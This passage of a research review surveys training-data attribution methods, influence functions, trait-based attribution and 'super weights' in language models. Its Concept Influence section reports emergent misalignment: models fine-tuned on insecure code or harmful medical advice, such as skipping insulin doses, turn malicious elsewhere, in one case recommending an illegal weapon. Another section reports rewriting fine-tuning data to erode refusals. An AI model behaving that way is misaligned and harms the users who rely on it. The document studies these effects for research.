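Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared how training passages influence a model's answers to factual questions and math problems in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used EK-FAC to score a sample of five million training passages for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model got 40 factual questions and 40 math problems of types it could usually solve, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

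The top 500 passages contained the answer to a factual question 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, which got more obscure questions. For the math problems, the figures were 7% and 0%. Answers missing from the sample don't explain these low figures, since the researchers found intermediate results for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems in lower-ranked passages.

The high-ranking passages for math problems often showed a method instead. The top 100 passages included code or a formula for calculating a slope for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A passage that scored high for one slope problem also tended to score high for the others, while the scores for different factual questions were mostly unrelated.

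Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from many passages rather than looking up stored solutions. This fits the results, but they acknowledge that the decisive passages might instead be so rare that the sample missed them. They also scored only the feed-forward weights and treated attention as fixed. They did not retrain the models without the passages that showed a method, so we don't know how much the models needed them.

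### Removing sentences to find out what they taught

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, retrained their models. They chose properties that they could find by searching the training text, so that they had an answer key for the influence scores. The procedure for each property was:

1. Find the training sentences with the property, such as those containing "himself" or another reflexive pronoun.
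2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another, from the same starting parameters, on the corpus without those sentences.
3. Keep the test items that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
4. Rank training sentences by their influence on those items, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

The models use the architecture of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Sindlinger and colleagues trained them on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. They trained another model on Wikipedia to trace facts. The smaller models have 125 million parameters and the larger ones have 356 million.

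The grammar tests use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the property being tested, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself." A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. For facts, it must rank the right answer above all other candidates in three phrasings.

The pairs also make it possible to isolate the property in the influence scores. If I(z, s) is the influence of training sentence z on test sentence s, the contrast score is

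ΔI(z) = I(z, correct sentence) − I(z, incorrect sentence).

A training sentence about boys getting hurt supports both versions, so most of its influence cancels. A sentence with "himself" should support only the correct version. The table gives results for the largest Common Corpus model and the Wikipedia model. Precision is the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that have the property, using whichever influence method did best.

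| Property | Example of a pair | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Words like "anymore" | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| Word order after "which" | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
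| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | (same) | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, and TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC on facts. Plain gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian, was usually the weakest. On facts, all three did far better than chance, which was very low because the sentences about any one fact were a tiny share of the more than five million the researchers scored.

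In ordinary use, nobody has the incorrect counterpart of a sentence to subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked almost as well for "there are," "which" and the facts, but much worse for reflexives and words like "anymore." (Concept Influence, a different approach, measures the effect on a trait inside the model rather than on a sentence's loss.)

### How good the answer key is

BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, where the best influence method scored 30%. This gap follows from the setup. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the pronoun, so BM25's contrast score picks out sentences with the word "himself," and the researchers had used the same kind of word search to define the property. BM25 roughly matched the best influence method on the "which" questions and did worse on everything else.

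The contrast also partly explains BM25's poor result on facts. Subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" leaves only the difference between the two countries, so any sentence about France scores as high as one about Paris and France. BM25 did much better when the team used only the correct sentence, which is closer to how Chang and colleagues used it.

The filters for "there are" sentences and "which" questions relied on automatic grammatical analysis and made mistakes. In a hand-checked sample, 93% of the sentences the "there are" filter selected were correct, and it found 78% of those it should have. For "which" questions, both figures were 62%. Some apparent errors of the influence methods may therefore be errors in the filters' labels, and some sentences the filters missed stayed in the filtered corpus.

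Chance may also have affected which test items the study kept. The full and filtered models saw their sentences in different random orders, and each comparison used only one pair of models. On the "there are" pairs, the filtered model lost 69 items that the full model had got right and gained one that it had got wrong, so the missing sentences clearly made the difference. On the Wikipedia facts, it lost 261 but gained 158. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing a fact can eliminate a competing answer to another question. Differences between training runs could produce the same pattern. If those differences cause about as many losses as gains, more than half of the 261 facts might have been lost for reasons unrelated to the removed sentences. Training a second model on the full corpus in a new order would show how many.

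This affects how to interpret the low precision on facts, because an influence method can't correctly trace a change to sentences that didn't cause it. Influence functions did best on "there are", which is also the most trustworthy result.

### What the other top-ranked sentences contained

The model may still have learned something relevant from a sentence without the property. Many of the top-ranked sentences for reflexives contained a partial cue, like "The boy hurt his knee," which also links a boy to a masculine pronoun. Precision on reflexives was higher for models trained on less text. Larger models may learn the pattern from a wider range of sentences, in which case lower precision would not mean worse attribution.

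Sindlinger and colleagues cite some evidence that such indirect support is real. In a concurrent study of 15 grammatical phenomena, Dai, Zhou and others removed the most influential sentences that their filters had not matched. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of random sentences.

The results for facts were further from what a person would expect. Among K-FAC's top-ten sentences for the Wikipedia model, 66% named only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France, and only 19% named both. Overall, 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling every gradient to length one. In a three-word fragment, a single name accounts for much of the gradient, so scaling makes the fragment look very relevant.

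All of these models are small, and results for facts may not carry over to larger ones. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of several sizes on ten datasets. The choice of dataset mostly affected the losses of small and large models in the same way, but the agreement was weakest on two question-answering tests, one of them on trivia. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often when the model was larger, so the 19% might also rise with size.

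### When there is no short list of sources

Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that named both entities in a fact. If an entity appeared in fewer than 30,000 sentences, they also removed the sentences that named it alone. Accuracy on facts fell surprisingly little, by 3.7 percentage points on Common Corpus and 3.2 on Wikipedia. The model trained on all of Wikipedia got 659 of the facts it was fairly tested on right, and the model trained on the filtered version still got 398 of those right. Some supporting sentences may have remained because the search missed unusual spellings of names. But a model can also get a fact right by combining weak hints, such as the typical nationality of a surname and the most common answer to questions of that type.

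Suppose that 10,000 training sentences each raise the log-probability of an answer by 0.0005. Together they raise it by 5, making the answer about 150 times as likely. Removing any ten of them lowers its probability by only about 0.5%. The answer depends heavily on the training data, but no short list of sentences accounts for it. An attribution method will still return a top ten, because it can rank sentences however small their effects are.

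A ranking should come with an estimate of how much of the total effect its top entries account for. Ruis and colleagues found that influence at the top of their rankings followed a power law, proportional to 1/rᵅ at rank r. If this held for all five million passages, the top 500 would account for about 1% of the total with α = 0.5 but about 25% with α = 0.9. Rankings that look similar at the top can therefore describe a prediction with a few main sources or one with millions of minor ones.

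Removing a short list of training passages can affect a model's predictions when the corpus is small. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a model on two million tokens from old books. Reversing the usual direction of attribution, they briefly trained the finished model toward and away from a generated sentence, then measured which training passages' losses changed most. Retraining from scratch without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages led to a higher loss on the generated sentences than retraining without the top choices of BM25 or TrackStar. But they tested only a handful of sentences, and 100 passages were 0.6% of the corpus. The same share of Chang and colleagues' corpus would be about two million passages.

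### Deleting influential samples and rewriting them

If many samples teach the same behavior, deleting some of them should have little effect, even if the ranking is right. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report such a result for fine-tuning, the later training stage in which a model learns to respond to instructions. They studied whether four open models with one to seven billion parameters declined to answer unanswerable questions, and used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning samples that most encouraged or discouraged this. One encouraging sample is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with a response explaining that a fictional character doesn't have one.

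The team selected 2.5% of the samples, deleted them or doubled their weight, and retrained the model. The effects were weak and unstable, sometimes went in the wrong direction, and were not reliably larger than those from randomly selected samples. In a fine-tuning test by Ruis and colleagues, however, deleting influential samples lowered accuracy more than deleting random ones, so the outcome may depend on the task.

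Luo and colleagues then kept the selected questions but rewrote the responses. This changed the models' behavior strongly in the intended direction, and more than rewriting random samples did. For example, the original OLMo2-7B model scored 0.84 on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Deleting the samples that most encouraged refusal left the score at 0.83, while rewriting them to encourage compliance lowered it to 0.42. Rewriting random samples lowered it to 0.63.

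The influence scores were therefore useful for choosing which samples to rewrite. But rewriting gives the model new text to learn from, so its large effect does not show that the original responses caused the original behavior. Deleting the samples tests this more directly, and it had little effect.

### How far the methods agree

An attribution list would be more convincing if different methods produced the same one. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares twelve methods on seven language models, each fine-tuned on five datasets. The four families of methods compare samples by their gradients, the model's internal signals, the output of a separate text-embedding model, or shared words. The paper uses 1,000 random samples for each combination of model and dataset.

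Rankings from different families had little in common, and those from gradients and text embeddings were almost unrelated. Even within a family, the rank correlations were mostly moderate. The pattern held across models, so it doesn't seem to be specific to one setup.

Schoenegger and Roth found better agreement between methods when they used another test. For two training samples, they used the difference between one method's scores to predict which sample another method would rank higher. Within families of methods, these predictions were often correct more than 75% of the time, even for some pairs of methods whose rankings were nearly uncorrelated on average. They conclude that such methods agree on the relative importance of samples.

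That conclusion seems too generous. The prediction uses a fitted weight that can be negative, so a method that ranks everything in the opposite order counts as a perfect predictor. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, is 0.5 when two rankings order 75% of pairs the same way and −0.5 when they order 75% of pairs in opposite ways. An average near zero with high predictability therefore suggests that the methods agree for some test inputs and give reversed rankings for others. A user who wants to know which samples helped and which hurt would get contradictory answers.

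Small changes to one method can also affect its results. Sindlinger and colleagues compared K-FAC and EK-FAC on 16 test pairs per property, and the two versions' scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.97. Grosse and colleagues had saved memory by simplifying the gradients of the test sentences, and this shortcut reduced the correlation with the other versions to between 0.20 and 0.75. Its precision was still within six percentage points of the best version's for every property. The versions found similar proportions of sentences with the right property but differed in which sentences they ranked as most influential.

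## Attribution to parts and traits of training samples

A ranking of training samples does not show which part of each sample mattered, and this is hard to guess when a photograph contains a dog, a sheep and a fence. A heat map marks a region of the test picture, but does not show which training samples the model learned to use it from. Several researchers have therefore combined the two methods to find which part of which training sample drove a prediction.

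### Differentiating a sample's influence

Let I(z) = (1/n) ∇L(z_test) · H⁻¹∇L(z) be the influence-function estimate of how much removing training sample z changes the test loss. Suppose that we keep the sample and its label but change its features from x to x + δ. This is the same as removing the old version and adding the new one, z_δ, so the test loss changes by about I(z) − I(z_δ). For a very small change to a single feature xₖ, the difference becomes a slope:

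−∂I(z)/∂xₖ = −(1/n) ∇L(z_test) · H⁻¹ (∂/∂xₖ)∇L(z).

The derivative treats the trained parameters and H as constants, and its last factor is the rate at which the training gradient changes with the feature. When z is a photograph, the score estimates how fast the test loss would change if someone brightened pixel k and retrained the model. Coloring each pixel by its score gives a heat map of the training photograph for each test input.

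Koh and Liang derived this formula in 2017 and remarked that it could identify the features of a training sample most responsible for a prediction, but they used it to attack models. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) applied it and several variants to text classifiers. One test used film reviews that contained a numerical rating, such as "8/10," which the classifier had learned to rely on. The best variant listed a number among its top five words for 99% of the test reviews, compared with 78% for integrated gradients applied to the test review alone. Other variants did so for only about half.

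A slope can be misleading about which part of a training sample mattered. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) motivates its method with a regression in which the right answer is obvious. In a small version, the training samples are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with the label 1. The fitted weights are (1, 1), so the model predicts 1 for the test input (0, 1). Only the second sample contains any information about the second feature, x₂, and an exact split of the prediction gives all the credit to x₂ in that sample.

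The slopes, however, give that feature and the same sample's first feature equal scores for very small changes. Raising that feature from 1 to 1.1 lowers the prediction to 0.91, and raising the first from 0 to 0.1 lowers it to 0.90. The scores are equal because a slope also measures the effect of adding a feature the sample doesn't have. Bacha and George's method for images uses slopes, so their regression gives it little support.

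The mixed score also has the problems of both methods it combines, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge. It describes only a small adjustment to a finished model, like an influence function, and only tiny changes to pixels, like a gradient heat map.

### Regions of training photographs

Bacha and George fine-tuned ResNet-18, a network already trained on ImageNet, on PASCAL VOC 2012, a later edition of the collection with the tagged horses. They compared a test image with a training image by taking the cosine of the angle between their loss gradients. Unlike an influence function, this measure leaves out the Hessian and the lengths of the gradients. A high cosine means that a training step on one image should also lower the loss on the other. Their heat map shows the derivative of the cosine with respect to each pixel of the training image, averaged over 50 copies with random noise because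 the derivatives for a single copy fluctuate a lot.

They chose the cosine partly because influence functions repeatedly returned unusual training images with high losses, while the cosine found images that looked like the test image. This makes the results easier to interpret, but resemblance is not evidence of influence. Training images of dogs, for example, helped the Inception classifier recognize a fish.

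The maps depend on the test image. In a training photograph of a person with a dog, the high scores were on the person when the test image showed a person, and on the dog when it showed a dog.

To explain an error, Bacha and George look for the training images with the lowest cosine, because another training step on them should raise the test loss. When the network labeled a sheep as a dog, the two most harmful images were a dalmatian that resembled the sheep and a picture containing both a dog and a sheep. The map highlighted the dog in the second picture.

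An ordinary heat map can't explain the errors in their other example. They trained a network to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep. The test pictures had no square, and the network often mistook sheep for cows. GradCAM couldn't highlight the missing square that caused the error, so it mostly highlighted the sheep in the test picture. The most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and their maps highlighted the square. The horse classifier's tag was easier to find because it was also in the test pictures.

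Bacha and George checked the maps in two ways, both with small networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the first, they took 50 test images and, for each, the 20 most helpful images from a set the network had not trained on. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels of each helpful image, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the network for one more step on the result. The test loss fell by 0.078 on average when they kept the top 20% of pixels, and rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. When they kept 70%, the advantage over random pixels was no longer statistically significant.

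The maps therefore contain information about what a training step would do, but the test is less demanding than it looks. The paper's introduction calls it retraining, but it was a single training step. Random pixels are also scattered over the picture and destroy its shapes, while the top pixels may form a connected region, so random regions of the same shape would have been a fairer comparison.

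In the second check, Bacha and George added a colored patch to some of the training pictures of dogs, varying the share from 0% to 100%, and then added it to test pictures of ships. As the share of patched dogs rose, the network mistook more patched ships for dogs, and more of the top-scoring pixels in the harmful training images lay inside the patch. This should happen if the maps are right, but part of the rise in top-scoring pixels inside the patch could come from more training images having a patch to highlight. Bacha and George did not include a control like the uninformative watermark in the study by Clark and colleagues, such as a patch equally common on dogs and ships.

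### Scoring samples for a trait

The scores so far depend on a particular test input, including its exact wording if it is text. Someone who wants to know why a chatbot has become malicious is unlikely to care about one malicious sentence. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the loss on a test sentence with the strength of a trait inside the model.

At each layer, a language model represents a text x as a long list of signals, a(x). A direction v is another list of the same length, chosen so that the dot product v · a(x) is large when the text shows the trait. Kowal and colleagues took their directions for "evil" and "sycophancy" from earlier research on persona vectors. With the trait in place of the test loss, the influence formula becomes

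(1/n) ∇(v · a(x_test)) · H⁻¹∇L(z).

This estimates how much removing training sample z would change the trait's strength, so a negative value means that the sample encourages the trait. The method still needs a test text, but only as a context for measuring the trait.

Kowal and colleagues tested this on **emergent misalignment**, which Betley and others described in 2025. A language model fine-tuned on bad behavior in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, can start behaving badly in unrelated conversations. Attribution is hard here because the training samples responsible may have no words or topics in common with the behavior they cause.

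The team fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, on insecure code, bad medical advice, extreme opinions or wrong solutions to school math problems. Half of each dataset was bad and half normal. In one of the bad samples, a person with diabetes asks about skipping insulin doses and the response recommends skipping every third one. The team ranked the samples, removed those with the most influence on a trait, retrained the model and had another language model rate its answers from 0 to 100.

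Concept Influence did better than standard influence functions on all four datasets for the evil trait in Qwen. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of samples could make a model more evil than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the full dataset raised the evil score to about 1, while the selected samples raised it to about ten times that.

These effects are much stronger than those Luo and colleagues found with their deletions. The two results are compatible because half of the data here taught the behavior, and the researchers removed much larger shares of the data than Luo and colleagues did.

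One example suggests why the trait helps. A fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending an illegal weapon, with asides about identity checks and free speech law. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training samples by topic, using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal signals into many features. Standard influence functions ranked topics such as legal terms and tax relief highest, while Concept Influence favored conspiracy theories, criminality and the history of slavery. Under Concept Influence, most of the influence came from the bad half of the data.

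Concept Influence takes as long to compute as standard influence functions: 1,170 seconds for 1,000 samples, against 1,161. Neither figure includes the preparation of the inverse Hessian. The savings that the paper reports come from two simpler scores:

- **Vector Filter** (57 seconds) is the dot product of v with the model's signals for the training sample. It measures how strongly the sample shows the trait.
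- **Projection Difference** (142 seconds) subtracts the same quantity for the model's own response to the sample's prompt. A sample scores high if it shows more of the trait than the model already does.

Kowal and colleagues derive Vector Filter and Projection Difference as approximations to Concept Influence by substituting the identity matrix for both the Hessian and a matrix that links the training sample to the test text. This removes nearly everything that made the score an estimate of the effect of training. Vector Filter is closer to a search for malicious text, which works well if such text causes the problem. It sometimes failed completely on the math dataset, where wrong sums don't look malicious. Projection Difference did better there, and it was the best method for sycophancy in Qwen on the medical and opinion datasets.

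On ordinary data, searching for the trait was enough to prevent most of the rise in the model's evil score. OASST1 is a collection of volunteer-written conversations, 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on MTBench, a test of following instructions, from 38 to 67, but it also raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of samples that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same MTBench score, with an evil score of 0.8.

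### Which explanations help people

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared heat maps with training images in a study of 320 lay users. Each participant saw a picture, the label a ResNet-34 network had given it and the network's confidence, and had to decide whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heat map, and others saw the three most similar training images with the predicted label. Each answered 30 scored questions, about either ImageNet pictures or breeds of dog. The network had misclassified two thirds of the pictures, half of these because the researchers had altered them to fool it.

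| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heat map (GradCAM) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heat map (Extremal Perturbation) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the training images helped people most. The heat maps helped no more than one from a program that marks the most prominent object without access to the classifier. On dog breeds, training images and one type of heat map made people less accurate, largely because of the altered pictures. With unaltered dog pictures at their natural frequencies, people with training images were right 82.9% of the time. The network alone, with a confidence cutoff, was right 81.1% of the time, and people with heat maps were less accurate than the network.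 In a follow-up with machine learning researchers on ImageNet, six who saw training images averaged 76.7% and five who saw GradCAM maps averaged 68.0%.

This is evidence for showing people examples, but not for data attribution. The three images were the training images with the predicted label that were closest to the test picture in the network's last convolutional layer. Nobody estimated whether they had influenced the prediction. Some influential images might look nothing like the test picture, which would probably confuse someone trying to check the label.

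Similar examples can also make a wrong label look right. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) later showed 60 lay users five training images of birds with each prediction. When all five images came from the predicted species, users rejected only 22% of the classifier's errors. When the images came from the five most likely species, one from each, users rejected 49% of the errors, and their overall accuracy was 64.6% instead of 54.6%. But they also accepted fewer correct predictions, 80% instead of 91%. The study used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, while the real classifier was right 88.6% of the time. At that rate, users who saw five species would be right about 76% of the time and those who saw one species about 83%, while someone who accepted every prediction would be right 88.6% of the time.

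With doctors, the format of the AI's support made little difference. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian et al., 2024), 69 physicians diagnosed chest X-rays. When the AI's diagnosis was right, physicians were right 69% of the time if they also saw four typical images of that condition, 65% with a heat map, 64% with the diagnosis alone and 45% without AI. When the AI was wrong, all four figures were between 24% and 27%. The paper recommends the typical images, but the differences between the three kinds of AI support are well within the margin of error. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise found that most of the gain in visual reasoning came from the AI's prediction, with no significant difference between highlighted features and other kinds of support.

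Other results are mixed. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that explanations helped in experiments that included radiologists using heat maps. For tabular data, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites one study in which feature scores tended to make people trust wrong predictions, and another in which examples had this effect more strongly than feature scores when the AI was confident.

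Most of these studies asked whether a prediction was right. Fewer studies test what attribution is meant to explain, which is why the model made the prediction. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict whether an image classifier would label a picture correctly. They found that showing people the picture's nearest neighbors inside the network improved their predictions.

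Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested the mixed score. They planted misleading clues in film reviews, for example by inserting certain neutral adjectives only into positive ones, and trained a classifier on them. Nine graduate students then tried to identify the clues from reviews the classifier had got wrong, and could also test it on their own text. The students found 47% of the clues with highlighted words in influential training reviews, 32% with highlighted words in the test review, and 4% with whole training reviews. Most of those given whole reviews soon gave up. Finding one suspicious adjective in many long reviews takes much more work than comparing three photographs. With only nine participants, the gap between 47% and 32% could easily be due to chance.

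## A single weight that a language model cannot do without

A weight can have a very large effect on a model's output even when it has no meaning that a person can interpret. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found an extreme example in Llama-7B, a language model from Meta with about seven billion parameters. Setting one particular weight to zero makes the model produce gibberish.

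Yu and colleagues measured the damage with seven standard tests and with perplexity on two collections of text. Perplexity is e to the power of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 1,211 does as badly as if it were guessing among 1,211 equally likely tokens.

| Version of Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.67 | 7.08 |
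| One "super weight" set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 | 764 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| Super weight set to zero, its main effect restored | 50.1% | 721 | 476 |

Random guessing would average about 29% on these tests, so the damaged model kept a little of its ability. On LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. The 7,000 other weights were the largest in the model, and some were larger than the super weight. Removing them all lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the size of a weight is a poor guide to its importance.

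### How one weight affects every prediction

Llama-7B represents each token by a list of 4,096 numbers, called channels. Each layer adds its output to this list, so a large value stays there until a later layer cancels it. Part of each layer is a feed-forward block, which computes a longer list of hidden signals uₖ and combines them into one output per channel:

yⱼ = Σₖ Wⱼₖuₖ, with uₖ = SiLU(gₖ · h) × (vₖ · h).

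Here h is the normalized list of channels, SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and gₖ and vₖ are the incoming weights of hidden neuron k. The matrix W is called the down-projection. The super weight is the entry in row 3968 and column 7003 of the third layer's down-projection, so it controls how strongly neuron 7003 affects channel 3968.

In that layer, the super weight and the signal from neuron 7003 are both unusually large. Their product dominates channel 3968 and creates an enormous value that stays the same size through the following layers. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight, this value shrank by 75%. They use the same pattern to find super weights in other models, by running a single prompt and looking for a layer where the input and output of the down-projection both spike. The positions of the input and output spikes give the super weight's column and row, respectively.

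Later research traced the spike further back. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, gave a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, sequences of five random tokens. In one sequence, channel 894 had a value of 8.8 for the first token at the input of the second layer's feed-forward block, while every other channel stayed below 2. They prove that the block's output grows roughly with the square of such a value, because the block multiplies two signals that both grow in proportion to it. When they replaced the input with random numbers, the output had a spike if the largest number was in channel 894, but not if it was in either of two other channels they show.

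In Llama-2-7B, Mao and colleagues traced the spike to two columns of the down-projection. One of them, column 7890, contains the super weight that Yu and colleagues had listed for that model.

The spike depends far more on a token's position than on its meaning. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tried every token in the vocabularies of seven models and found that over 98% of them cause a spike when they come first in a text. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. This map turns very different tokens toward the direction that triggers the spike. After normalization, the spike outweighs all other channels, and the tokens' representations become almost identical. Many attention heads then give the first token most of their attention. When Mao and colleagues changed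 channel 894 from 8.8 to −7.5 or below, the first token's share of attention in the next layer fell from 89% to about 46%.

The spike is only part of the explanation. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the spike (last row of the table), the model recovered about 43% of the lost accuracy. The super weight also affects channel 3968 for all other tokens, though less noticeably.

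Removing the super weight made Llama-7B assign higher probabilities to very common tokens. The probability of "the" roughly doubled, and the probability of a comma rose about tenfold. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

### The search for super weights in other models

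Yu and colleagues list between one and six super weights for each of nine models from several families. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, removed the listed weights from five models and confirmed the collapse in all of them. Removing one weight from Mistral-7B lowered its accuracy on a four-choice science test from 80.3% to 25.6%, which is close to guessing. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but its accuracy on the test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so a model that can no longer write can still rank the right answer above three wrong ones.

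Subramanian and colleagues had no list of super weights for five other models, so they removed the two largest weights in each. They saw no effect and concluded that super weights are not universal. But Yu and colleagues had already shown that the largest weights are usually not the critical ones, so this test can't rule out super weights in these models. Mao and colleagues found the usual spike in one of the five, Llama-3.2-1B.

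Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, also found that the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B depends on very few components. Setting four individual signals, rather than weights, to zero raised its perplexity from 18 to 1.6 million. They also asked a model with 70 billion parameters for the capital of France while disabling three critical signals one after another. The probability of "Paris" was 74% after the first, 46% after the second and 0.0005% after the third. Scores from removing one item at a time could easily miss such a group.

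Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made the model repeat itself. Removing ten experts from DeepSeek-R1 lowered its score on a set of math problems from 97.6% to 4.0%, although its perplexity rose only from 3.3 to 5.2. Removing randomly chosen experts had almost no effect.

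An expert contains millions of weights, so these results don't show that any single weight is critical. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for critical single weights in several mixture-of-experts models. Only the Qwen3 model stopped writing coherent text when such weights were removed, and they were in the same three experts. The other models had spikes too, but removing the weights that seemed to cause them did little damage. Wesel suggests that a single weight is less critical when training spreads tokens evenly over the experts, but did not test this.

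The spikes may be a side effect of the models' design. Sun and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs. Extra normalization reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 92, while perplexity barely changed, from 10.1 to 10.0. If a super weight matters mainly because it creates the spike, a model with this design may not depend on one.

### Importance without meaning

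The super weight matters to almost every prediction, but it doesn't explain any particular one. Removing it makes "cold" much less likely after "Winter is", and would have a similar effect on "Paris" after a question about France. Its high score therefore doesn't show why the model preferred "cold" to "warm".

The value that the super weight creates carries almost no information about the text either. Sun et al., in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that such values stay largely constant whatever the input, so they do little to distinguish a text about winter from one about France. The paper describes them as bias terms, constants that a network adds to its signals.

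The super weight helps the model direct its attention and keeps common words from crowding out the others. Knowing this helps explain how language models work, but a person couldn't use it to check the reasoning behind an answer, as they could with a concept such as "season" or "capital city".

It may also be hard to improve a model by training only its most important weights. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B on the science questions, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 26.3%. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down-projections, accuracy rose from 60.7% to 64.2%. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, so nearly all of the 4,096 largest weights were not super weights, although Subramanian and colleagues present the result as one about super weights. The comparison with random weights also rests on a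 single run.

### Three scores for one parameter

The experiments with Llama-7B scored a weight by removing it. Gradients provide two other common scores. For parameter θⱼ and output f, the three are:

- **Removal:** the output minus the output with θⱼ set to zero.
- **Gradient:** ∂f/∂θⱼ, the slope of the output along the parameter.
- **Gradient times value:** θⱼ · ∂f/∂θⱼ, a straight-line estimate of the removal score.

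A weight's gradient and the effect of removing it can give very different estimates of its importance. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3. Moderate increases improved accuracy very slightly, while setting the weights to zero destroyed it. The gradient at the current value might therefore give little indication of the collapse.

The gradient has a second problem, which shows up in a network with two weights:

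f(x) = a · max(0, bx), with x positive.

The weights a = 2 and b = 3 give f(x) = 6x for positive x and zero for negative x, and so do a = 6 and b = 1. The two networks make the same predictions, but their gradients with respect to the weights differ.

| Score | a = 2, b = 3 | a = 6, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for a | 3x | x |
| Gradient for b | 2x | 6x |
| Gradient times value for a | 6x | 6x |
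| Gradient times value for b | 6x | 6x |
| Removal of a or b | 6x | 6x |

Measured by gradients, a matters more than b in the first network, but b matters six times as much as a in the second. Gradient times value avoids this disagreement by giving each weight a score of 6x, the full output, in both networks. Each network's two scores therefore add up to 12x, twice the output.

The same thing happens in deeper ReLU networks without biases. If we multiply all the weights of one layer by a positive number c, the output is also multiplied by c:

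f(cW) = c · f(W).

Taking the derivative with respect to c at c = 1 gives

Σⱼ θⱼ · ∂f/∂θⱼ = f, summing over the weights of that layer.

Each layer's scores add up to the whole output, so the scores in a network with L layers add up to L times the output. The layer totals can't show that one layer matters more than another, because they are equal by construction.

*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) proves a more detailed version. At every hidden neuron of such a network, the scores of the incoming weights, including any bias, add up to the same total as those of the outgoing weights. Each neuron therefore has one total, though that total can be divided among its weights in many ways.

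### Different weights, same function

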